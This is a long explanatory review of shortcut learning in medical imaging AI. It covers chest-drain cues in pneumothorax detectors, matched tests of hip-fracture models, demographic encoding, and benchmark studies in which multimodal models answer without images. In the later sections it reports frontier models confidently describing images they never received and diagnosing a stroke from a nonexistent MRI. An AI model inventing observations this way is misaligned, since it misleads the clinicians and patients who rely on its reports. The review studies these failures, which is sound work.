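An external test can reveal a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, almost equally well in both datasets. If COVID-19 was more common among men in both, a detector could use sex as a cue and do well on both tests. The detectors also relied on the patient's position, a cue that partly carried over between the datasets. The team concluded that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the detectors' performance. This inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much the detectors used sex.

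Cues from routine medical care, such as chest drains, are also likely to appear in images from other hospitals. Zech and colleagues pointed out that a network could associate pneumonia with portable X-rays, because hospitals use portable machines for their sickest patients.

Models can infer age, sex and race from X-rays from any hospital. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally can't see in an X-ray. The networks had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays from external datasets. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUC of only 0.55, and predicting it from disease labels gave at most 0.61. In most cases, the networks did almost as well with only a ninth of the image.

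Networks trained only to detect disease also pick up this information. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained disease models on X-rays from a Boston hospital, froze everything except the final layer, and retrained that layer to predict age, sex or race. The frozen layers contained substantial information about all three. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.93 for predicting sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race from a disease model trained on Stanford images. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, tested RAD-DINO, a general-purpose X-ray model. They recovered sex almost perfectly from its output on both Stanford and NIH images, and age with AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87.

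*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) cautions that a model may contain this information without using it to diagnose disease. But there is indirect evidence that some models do use it. Among the models that Yang and colleagues trained to recognise X-rays with no finding, those that encoded age more strongly also had larger differences in error rates between old and young patients (a correlation of 0.82). When Askari and Golnari removed much of the demographic information from a model's output, the differences between age groups in how often it missed disease shrank.

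Using age isn't always a mistake. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that a model might judge a patient more likely to have COVID-19 because the patient is elderly. He said this shortcut is "not wrong per se", but a doctor would not expect it from an X-ray reading. A radiologist who knows a patient's age may take it into account too. But a doctor who has already considered the patient's age might assume the model's answer is based only on the lungs, and so count age twice.

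The AUC can also fail to reveal a model's use of demographic cues. If a model raises the score of every patient in one group by the same amount, the ranking within that group stays the same, and so the AUC for that group does too, just as knowing the hospital didn't help to rank patients within Mount Sinai. But more patients in the group may then score above a shared cut-off. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model's AUC differed significantly between race groups, but false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median differences were 12 and 6 extra false alarms per 100 images without the finding. The pattern fits a demographic shortcut, but differences in illness or labeling between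 the groups could also produce it.

Yang and colleagues showed that a good overall result at a new hospital is weak evidence about these errors. Models with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere. But in 5 of 16 combinations of finding and patient group, the models with the smallest differences between groups in Boston tended to have the largest differences elsewhere. One model trained at Stanford judged sick men and sick women to be healthy at almost the same rate there, but in Boston its rate was 3.2 percentage points higher for women.

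Some recent systems perform only slightly worse in external tests. The company Perceptra and Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok trained one on the hospital's X-rays, using labels that software extracted from reports and radiologists then corrected. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.994 at Siriraj and 0.970 at 13 other Thai hospitals, again measured against labels that radiologists had confirmed. Sensitivity, the share of positive cases detected, fell from 92.4% to 82.2%.

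This is strong evidence that the system doesn't depend mainly on marks found only in Siriraj's images. It is weaker evidence that the system uses the same signs as radiologists, because the 13 hospitals also have patients with similar devices and see more disease in older people.

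## Tests on subgroups and matched patients

An external test changes many things at once, and it can't expose a cue that works in every hospital. Researchers who suspect a particular cue can test the unchanged model on cases where relying on that cue would give the wrong answer, such as sick patients without the cue or healthy patients with it. Pfungst did much the same when he had people ask Clever Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves.

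One way to test whether a model relies on a shortcut cue is to divide the sick patients into those with the cue and those without it, and measure the model's performance on each group. Another is matching, or choosing healthy patients who resemble the sick ones in every recorded respect except the disease.

### Chest drains and collapsed lungs

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a copy of CheXNet, a network trained on the ChestX-ray14 images and their report-based labels. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a chest drain. He then sorted the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether he could see a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

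The team calls this problem hidden stratification. One label covers several distinct groups of patients, and nobody has recorded which group each patient belongs to.

A comparison with radiologists would not necessarily have revealed this reliance on drains. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) compared a related model, CheXNeXt, with practising radiologists. According to the review *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging*, the model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.944 and the radiologists' average was 0.940, which was not a significant difference. These figures don't show how the model would have done on patients without drains.

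Patients with an untreated pneumothorax matter most, because the condition can kill but is usually harmless once treated. A hospital that bought such a model to catch missed cases would rely on it for the patients on whom it performs worst.

The team also reports that the model's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct, was 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference in detection. If both values count the same false alarms, the smaller group will have a lower predictive value even when the model detects both groups equally well. With four drained cases for every undrained one, equal detection would give about 0.90 and 0.69.

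The three AUCs don't quite fit together either. If the team compared both subgroups with the same healthy patients, the overall AUC should be a weighted average of the other two:

overall AUC = (share with drains × AUC with drains) + (share without × AUC without)

If 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, as reported, the overall score would be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 ≈ 0.91, not 0.87. Later annotations, made largely by non-experts, show drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax cases in the test set, or 63%. That share gives 0.88, and rounding could explain the remaining difference. The 80% may be too high, or the team may have compared the subgroups with different healthy patients. The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 remains in either case.

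A gap between subgroups doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, because one group may simply be harder to diagnose. In the same paper, a hip-fracture model detected 98% of all fractures but only 90% of the subtle ones, and no suspicious cue was involved. Perhaps untreated pneumothoraces are harder to detect because they are smaller, and doctors leave them alone for the same reason.

Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, provide good evidence against that explanation. They froze eight large pretrained image models and trained a simple classifier on top of each, using 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax that a radiologist had outlined. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.964. Among the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, the classifiers detected 84% to 97% of those with a drain present, depending on the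 model, but only 44% to 58% of those without one.

Size can't explain much of that difference, since all of these pneumothoraces were small, and drains were about as common among the smallest (77%) as among the largest (71%). When the team trained the models to outline the collapsed area, the models did badly in both groups. No model scored above 0.31 on images without a drain or 0.26 on images with one, where 1 is a perfect overlap with the radiologist's outline. So the models were much better at identifying which images showed a pneumothorax when a drain was present, but no better at locating it.

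Li and colleagues describe the results for patients without drains as no better than guessing, which is too strong a claim. A model that detects half of the sick patients is guessing only if it also flags half of the healthy ones.

Untreated cases are also easier to detect than these results suggest. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) had an AI coding agent develop two pneumothorax models from the ChestX-ray14 images. For the second model, a clinician instructed the agent to reduce the model's reliance on drains. Among patients without drains, the second model had an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.701 for the first, on X-rays from Nagoya in Japan, and 0.963 compared with 0.873 on a public collection, VinDr-CXR. Some of the gain may have come from general improvements to the training, but the evidence must have been in the images. X-rays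 with drains accounted for 40% of the first model's false alarms and 19% of the second's, compared with about 16% expected from a model that ignored drains.

Other developers have avoided the problem by leaving out X-rays with drains. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* describes two systems developed this way, both with AUCs above 0.94. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial system on several subgroups, including patients with drains. The system seems to have passed, and they concluded that a comprehensively trained network can be resilient to the problem.

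### Newer image-text models

Many recent X-ray models learn from images paired with text, such as radiologists' reports, instead of a fixed list of labels. A user can then test for a finding by name without training the model further. The model measures whether an image is closer to the phrase "Chest Pneumothorax" or to "Chest No Findings".

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six CLIP-based models in this way on ChestX-ray14. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the patients with pneumothorax had drains, on a scale that adjusts for how rare the finding is, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, is not reassuring because it could not detect pneumothorax at all on X-rays from Boston (AUC 0.45).

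MedCLIP, one of the five, looked much better in a later test. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, trained simple classifiers on MedCLIP's frozen image features, using the report-based labels of ChestX-ray14. The final classifier's AUC was 0.839 overall, 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The gap between the last two was 0.028, compared with 0.17 for the CheXNet copy.

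But these gaps probably don't measure the same thing. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the patients without pneumothorax by whether they had a drain. Within each group, either everyone has a drain or nobody does, so the drain can't help the model rank patients. Neither group contains the mixed pairs that would expose a shortcut, such as an untreated patient with pneumothorax and a patient who has a drain but no pneumothorax.

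The overall AUC includes the mixed pairs, but it doesn't show how much the classifier relies on drains. Given the sizes of the groups, the classifier would score 0.839 if it ranked about 85% of mixed pairs correctly whichever patient had the drain, which would suggest little reliance on drains. It would also score 0.839 if it ranked 95% correctly when the patient with the condition had the drain and only 64% when the other patient did, which would suggest considerable reliance.

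The drain labels are another weak point. For patients without pneumothorax, the labels came from software, which found drains in 46% of them, compared with 11% in the X-rays that Li and colleagues used. Pedersen and colleagues checked five of the images themselves and found that the software had missed a drain in three. Such errors mix patients with and without drains, which would tend to shrink any gap between the two groups.

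Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, measured the mixed pairs directly with two test sets of X-rays from Stanford. In one set, the drain agreed with the diagnosis (patients had both a pneumothorax and a drain, or neither). In the other, it conflicted (patients had only one of the two). They trained a conventional network, DenseNet, end to end, and trained small classifiers on top of two frozen medical image-text models.

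| Model | AUC when drain and disease agree | AUC when they conflict |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.898 | 0.642 |

The DenseNet's AUC of 0.226 is far worse than guessing. It means that in more than three-quarters of the conflicting pairs, the model gave the higher score to the patient with a drain but no pneumothorax. The image-text models did better but still lost most of their ability to tell the patients apart.

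Kina and Petersen deliberately skewed the training data so that 75% of the patients with pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of those without it did not. The correlation was even stronger in the X-rays used by Li and colleagues, where drains appeared in 74% of patients with pneumothorax and 11% of those without, so the skew alone is little reason for caution. A better reason is that Kina and Petersen kept only images that their software labeled for drains with high confidence, which may have made the cue unusually easy to see. The test sets were also small, with 100 images in total.

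A model can also show no gap between subgroups because it fails on all of them. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked several image-text models yes/no questions about ChestX-ray14 images. Two of them, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, answered "no" for all 432 pneumothorax cases. Yet in a sample of 150 of those cases, Qwen2.5-VL reported a drain in 53%. It could apparently recognise drains but did not use them as a sign of pneumothorax. A subgroup test would have found equal performance with and without drains, since the model detected no pneumothorax in either group.

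### Hip fractures

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, used matching to test for many cues at once, rather than a single visible one such as a drain. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York. Software that read the radiologists' notes labeled about 3% of the X-rays as showing a fracture. The researchers passed the images through a network pretrained on everyday photographs and fitted a simple classifier to its output. On 5,970 ordinary test images, the classifier had an AUC of 0.78.

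The hospital's records also supplied 19 other variables. Five described the patient: age, sex, body-mass index, pain and whether the patient had recently fallen. The rest described the hospital's procedures, such as the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. The team could predict all of them from the X-ray to some degree, and could predict the model of scanner almost perfectly.

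Many of the variables also predicted fractures. A doctor who suspects a broken hip orders the X-ray more urgently, and may send the patient to a different department with a different machine. The team predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 using only the hospital variables known when the X-ray was taken. This beat the image classifier, and adding the image didn't improve the prediction.

To test whether the image classifier depended on these variables, the team kept all 207 fracture images from the test set and matched each one with the fracture-free X-ray whose recorded variables were most similar. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which puts numbers, such as age, and categories, such as scanner model, on a common scale. They repeated the matching with progressively longer lists of variables.

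| How the team chose X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| All available | 0.78 |
| At random, one per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The 95% confidence interval for the last result runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the classifier did no better than guessing. The fractures were the same in every row. If the classifier had recognised broken bones, it should still have ranked many of them above unbroken ones from similar patients. Matching on age and sex alone, a common precaution, would have left the problem almost entirely undetected.

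The team built this weak model quickly so that they could compare many variants. They trained it with only 572 fracture images. They also shrank every X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and reduced the network's output to ten numbers per image, which may have erased the finer signs of a fracture. The result is therefore little evidence of what neural networks can learn, but it does show that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 for hip fracture with no measurable ability to detect the fracture itself.

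Badgeley and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on a hip-fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed at the University of Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 both on randomly chosen comparison images and after matching, so its performance didn't depend on the variables in the test. It was not equally good on all patients, however, as this is the same model that missed more of the subtle fractures.

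The team suggests several reasons for the difference. The Adelaide model had twice as many training images, fractures made up 12% of them instead of 3%, and people had partly checked the labels by hand. All the patients came from an emergency department, so their care probably varied less. The developers had trained a separate network to find the hip joint and crop the image around it. This kept the joint at high resolution and removed the edges of the film, where hospitals' markers often appear.

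The Adelaide test was easier to pass because the records there contained fewer variables to match on. But a variable missing from the records could explain an AUC of 0.99 only if it separated patients with and without fractures almost perfectly. Few background variables could do that, so the model probably recognises fractures.

The pneumothorax results show that a very high score is not enough, although the higher-scoring model in this pair did pass. The best classifier in the study by Li and colleagues had an AUC of 0.964 and still missed about half of the small pneumothoraces without drains. Before these tests, its score would have looked much like the Adelaide model's.

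A doctor might count a patient's background twice without knowing that the image model has already used it. Badgeley and colleagues also estimated how much this reduces performance, by simulating a doctor who combines the model's output with the five patient variables as if the two were independent evidence. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model trained on the image and the patient variables together.

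### The limits of matching

Researchers can match patients only on variables that someone has thought of and recorded. ChestX-ray14 came without drain labels, so nobody could run the drain test until a radiologist had noticed the pattern and gone through the images by hand. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* likewise says that a subgroup of tissue images can be tested only if the data include the information that identifies it. Badgeley and colleagues add that the largest public X-ray collections lack the scanner and hospital details that their test needed.

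Researchers can also mistake a recorded variable for the cause of a performance gap. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women, even when the training data contained equal numbers of both. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) traced much of this gap to drains. Among the Stanford patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men had drains but only 14.7% of the women, so a model that relied on drains would raise more false alarms for men. When the team chose test patients so that drains were equally common in both sexes, the gap was no longer significant. Without data on drains, researchers might have attributed the gap to anatomy.

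Clustering can help find cues that nobody suspects. The researcher groups test images that the model represents similarly, then compares the groups with the most and fewest errors. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for pneumothorax, drains appeared in 17% of the cases in the high-error group and 84% in the low-error group. Olesen and colleagues used a similar method on a model for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and found a cue they hadn't been looking for, heart monitor cables. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the images they checked from the worst group and 10% from the best. Among patients who had it, the pattern reversed, with 50% in the worst group and 99% in the best. But a person still has to spot what differs between the groups, so the method won't work for a cue that people can't see.

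Matching can also remove real evidence. Older and lighter patients break their hips more often, partly because their bones are weaker, and a network might detect some of that weakness in an X-ray. If the comparison patients are just as old and light, this information no longer helps to tell them apart, and the AUC falls even though the model was using a real sign of risk. This could explain some of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 at Mount Sinai. The final drop to 0.52 is harder to explain this way, because a broken bone remains visible however similar the patients are.

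## Tests that take away the evidence experts use

Matching removes the cues around a broken bone and leaves the bone in the picture. Researchers can instead remove what an expert would look at and keep everything else. If a model still agrees with the labels, it must be using something other than the expert's evidence.

Suppose a team doubts a COVID-19 detector and blacks out the lungs in every X-ray. The team could run the existing detector on the altered images, which tests whether that detector needs the lungs. Or it could train a new detector on the altered images, which tests whether the rest of the picture is enough to predict the label. If the new detector does well, the data contain a shortcut, but the original detector may not have used it.

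Running the finished model without the evidence also can't show for certain whether it ignores the evidence when it has it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell this from an answer alone, so comparing a model's answers with and without an image is only a proxy. A radiologist who has lost the film might still guess correctly from the patient's history, but that doesn't mean she ignores films. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the images and 60% without them, only the extra 20 points are evidence that it can read images. We don't know how it reached the other 60 when it had the images.

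### Scans and X-rays without the relevant evidence

A brain MRI is a stack of slices, but a dataset may include only selected slices. *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset* reports high accuracy in classifying tumours from such a dataset, even with no information about the tumour itself. The proposed explanation is that radiologists had chosen the slices. They would choose ones that show the tumour, and some types of tumour grow in particular places. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice from that level would be a strong hint. Whatever the source of the labels, the choice of slice is a trace of an expert's decision, like a chest drain, and it remains after the tumour is removed from the image. No other paper that used the dataset had mentioned the problem.

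Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling (2024) chose labels that no expert could read from the image, so they had no evidence to remove. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The labels came from what the patients reported about their diet.

Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, reported in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the networks reached "surprising levels of accuracy". *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls the accuracy for refried beans moderate. The researchers attributed the results to confounders such as differences in X-ray equipment and markers from the clinics. They had little success removing these cues, because the networks learned others instead. Hill said the algorithm could even learn to predict the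 year an X-ray was taken.

Some of the accuracy may have come from the knees themselves. For instance, men and women differ in bone size and in how much beer they drink. But a network that used bone size to predict beer drinking would still be relying on a shortcut.

### A text-only model that beat radiologists

Many recent systems answer written questions about images, and developers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. The wording of the questions can be another source of shortcuts. For instance, "Where is the patient's pleural effusion?" implies that the patient has one.

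In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested how well a model could answer the questions in the ReXVQA benchmark from their wording alone. The benchmark has about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies from four US health systems, with answers drawn from radiologists' reports. The team took Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model that has about 3 billion weights and cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 of the public training questions with the X-rays removed. They chose this model because it came out about nine months before the benchmark, so its original training data was unlikely to include the questions.

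The model outscored every frontier multimodal model in the comparison on questions held back from training, including a private test set. Frontier multimodal models are the most capable general-purpose systems that accept both text and images, and some of those in the comparison are more than a hundred times larger. The model also beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. When asked to explain its answers, it described features of X-rays it had never received, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

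The result proves that a model can beat radiologists on this benchmark without being able to see. It is not evidence about the radiologists' skill, because the paper's main text and methods don't describe who they were or how many questions they answered, and the radiologists presumably hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same benchmark. The private questions also came from the same source as the training questions, so this was an internal test.

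The small model's result doesn't explain how the frontier models earned their scores, because the team had trained the small model specifically to find patterns in the text. The team then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They ran these four models unchanged on questions from six other benchmarks, leaving out the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images or videos. The share varied from 60% to 99% between benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones.

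These percentages make the models look worse than they are because they don't allow for guessing. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consisted of yes/no questions, so a model that scored 67% with the images and guessed at random without them would have kept 75% of its accuracy. The paper gives enough detail to subtract chance for two other benchmarks, MicroVQA, which covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA, which covers expert-level medicine. Both have up to five options per question, so guessing would score about 20%.

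| Benchmark | Model | With images | Without images | Share of above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA | GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |

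By this measure, the models kept between a quarter and two-thirds of their accuracy without images. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with the images and kept the least without them. Asadi and colleagues also write that every model's accuracy without images was higher than the gain from adding them. Gemini 3 Pro's gains of 36.7 points on MicroVQA and 39.9 on MedXpertQA contradict this, but those figures come from a later part of the paper and may reflect a separate run.

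Some of the accuracy that remains without the image is also legitimate. Many medical questions describe the patient's history, and a doctor who couldn't see the image would use that too.

The team then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without images, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. Part of this reduction is due to luck, since three models guessing at random among five options would eliminate 49% of the questions between them.

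The models' scores on the remaining questions are more informative. On MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below chance. It had answered all of these questions incorrectly without the images, so it would have scored zero if it had ignored the images and repeated its answers. Its low score suggests that it often did repeat them. On MedXpertQA, the three models scored between 39% and 52% on the remaining questions, so there the images often led them to the right answer.

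### What changed when a model knew the image was missing

In the tests described so far, nothing in the prompt revealed that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked it for a best guess with a reason. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two.

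GPT-5.1 had the same information about each question in both conditions. The team hypothesizes that when nothing tells the model the image is missing, it behaves as if there were one and uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when told to guess. They acknowledge that they haven't identified the mechanism. The extra instruction might instead have made the model more cautious. Either way, people who build benchmarks often look for questions with giveaway wording by asking a model to guess without the image, and this result means that check will miss some of them.

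Researchers wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist, sent them to several frontier models, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to check a nonexistent MRI for signs of a stroke, Gemini 3 Pro reported a large bright area on the left side of the brain and diagnosed an acute stroke. The models pointed out that the image was missing more often in their ordinary chat interfaces than when the researchers accessed them through software.

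A model's description of an image is therefore weak evidence that it used the image. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), researchers asked InternVL3-38B, an openly available model, which structure a "large hypodense mass" (one that looks darker than its surroundings) was growing from. The model named the pituitary gland whether it was given the relevant scan, an unrelated picture, or a blank image.

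### Questions that clinicians judged to need the image

If a question describes the patient's symptoms, a model that answers it without the image may be using the same evidence a doctor would. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested models on two sets of diagnostic questions, JAMA and NEJM, which pair short case descriptions with medical images. On the 1,141 JAMA questions, GPT-5 scored 86.6% with the images and 82.9% without them. Clinicians who reviewed the set thought most of its questions could be answered from the text, so this result is no reason to suspect a shortcut.

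On the 743 NEJM questions, removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 80.9% to 67.6%. The team selected 175 of these questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Their text contained no diagnostic clues, and some asked little more than "What is the diagnosis?" Each had five options, so random guessing would average 20%.

| Model | Without image | With image | Points the image added |
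|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.7% | 66.3% | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 67.4% | 30.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 37.7% | 61.7% | 24.0 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 33.7% | 58.9% | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 46.3% | 42.9 |

GPT-4o scored below chance because it usually declined to answer without the image, as a careful doctor would. GPT-5 answered 66 of the 175 questions correctly without the image, far too many to be luck, since guessing would have got about 35. Seeing the image raised its score by 28.6 points, so it was clearly using the images too. With the image, GPT-5 beat chance by 46.3 points, and it could get 17.7 of those points, or 38%, without the image.

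To find out where those points came from, the team kept the right answer and replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without image | GPT-5 with image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| One | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| Two | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| Three | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| All four | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to chance, so it must have been using the original wrong options to find the right one. It could have done this in at least two ways. People who write exam questions choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the option that has most in common with the others may be a good guess. Or GPT-5 may have seen the questions during training, since many such questions are online, and recognised them by their options. When the question is only "What is the diagnosis?", the options are almost the only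 text that distinguishes it from other questions. Gu and colleagues mention memorisation as a possibility, and this experiment can't rule it out.

Reordering the same options also lowered GPT-5's score without the image, from 37.7% to 32.0%. This could mean the model had memorised the positions of some answers, but the difference is only ten questions.

The team also replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". A model could have chosen this to indicate that the evidence was missing, but GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%. Ignoring "Unknown" would help, because guessing among the other four options gives 25% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing among all five.

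The results with the image are the best evidence in GPT-5's favour. Once all four wrong options were irrelevant, the text alone did not help it, but adding the image raised its score by about 71 points, to 90.9%. But irrelevant options are easy to eliminate. If the image shows a rash, a model can reject a hip fracture without knowing much about skin disease. The result shows that GPT-5 could recognise the general kind of problem in an image. It scored 66.3% with the original options, where it had to distinguish between similar diseases as an expert would.

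For 40 other questions, the team replaced the image with one showing a condition that had been among the wrong options, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% on the original images to 51.7% on the new ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models relied on learned associations between particular images and answers.

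That may explain part of the fall, but they acknowledge that the new images could also have been harder to interpret. A model that ignored the images would have given the original answers and scored zero. GPT-5 switched to the new correct answer about half the time, so its answers depended on the image, though less reliably than its original score suggested.

### Private questions and newer models

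Two objections apply to both papers. The models may have memorised some of the public questions, and newer models have since replaced them. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models*, addressed the first objection fully and the second in part. They generated 33,870 new questions from private radiology reports on cancer patients at one institution, so no model could have memorised the questions. They tested five models, then ran three of them again with blank images: Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and MedGemma 27B, a model designed for medicine.

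The table shows the results for questions that a language model wrote from the reports. Each cell gives the accuracy with the images, then with blank ones.

| Scans | Chance | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | MedGemma 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 32% | 62% / 61% | 44% / 39% | 65% / 36% |
| Liver MRI | 32% | 59% / 60% | 39% / 26% | 35% / 35% |
| Lung CT | 31% | 70% / 68% | 64% / 67% | 47% / 43% |
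| Brain MRI | 30% | 81% / 81% | 75% / 74% | 47% / 47% |

Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the radiologists' reports on 81% of the brain questions, whether the images were real or blank. A model therefore doesn't need memorisation to score highly without images.

The liver CT results show that it is hard to tell from a score how a model reached it. Claude agreed with the reports 62% of the time and MedGemma 65%, but blanking the images lowered MedGemma's agreement by 29 points and Claude's by only one.

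On a second set of questions, based on the standard categories that radiologists use in reports, Claude's accuracy rose from 56% with the lung images to 73% without them. If Claude had been using the images at all, they were making its answers less accurate.

Liu and colleagues can't say exactly which cues revealed the answers. The language model that wrote the questions may have left clues in the wording. All the patients had cancer, which makes some findings much more likely than others. Both cues would be available in every question set made this way, even if the reports were private.

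There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the models received 144 slices tiled into a single picture, each at most about 128 pixels wide, and couldn't scroll through the scan as a radiologist does. Claude may have gained nothing from the images because they contained too little detail, although MedGemma gained 29 points from the same pictures. Second, the team left out questions to which a model gave no valid answer in either run. If a model declined to answer some questions when the image was blank, those questions were excluded, and the rest may have been easier to guess.

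Refusals could complicate future tests too. Some researchers are trying to train models not to describe images they don't have. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes one attempt, which changes the training objective and tests the models with blank and wrong images. A model that declines when the image is missing will score low on tests that remove the image, even if it relies on the wording whenever there is one.

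GPT-5.6, a newer model, can also often choose the right answer from the options alone. In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026), it scored higher than the average human examinee on questions from Polish medical exams. When the researchers gave it only the five answer options from the text-only questions, it chose the right one 42.9% of the time. This isn't necessarily a shortcut, because some options may contain medical errors, and recognising them takes medical knowledge. In other cases, the model may infer the question from the options.

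The type of question can give away the answer. *ModaLens* (2026) asked models about chest X-rays, using a question about a specific finding when the original X-ray showed a disease and a general question when it didn't. A model could therefore match every label by answering "yes" to the specific questions and "no" to the general one. The researchers then substituted X-rays from other cases, so that this rule no longer worked, and compared the answers with the new images' labels. No model did better than chance. MedGemma 27B had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and negative cases) of 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5. The researchers caution that the result applies to this set of questions and not to MedGemma's ability to read X-rays in general.

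## Experiments that alter the cue or add experts' reasons to training

Researchers can test whether a model relies on a suspected cue by drawing the cue onto an image or covering it up, then checking whether the model's answer changes. This alters the image much less than withholding the lungs or the whole scan, which removes everything an expert would look at. If a model relies on the wrong cue, its developers can try to correct it by training it on the experts' reasons as well as their labels.

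### Ink around a mole

Before removing a suspicious mole, doctors often mark the skin beside it with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests how this ink affects a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. The network was already approved as a medical device in Europe and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified skin images, each with a diagnosis. The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 benign moles) without ink and then with it. They also cropped the ink out of the images.

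In the table, sensitivity is the share of melanomas the network detected, and specificity is the share of benign moles it classified as benign.

| Images | Sensitivity | Specificity | False alarms among 107 benign moles | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 95.7% | 84.1% | 17 | 0.969 |
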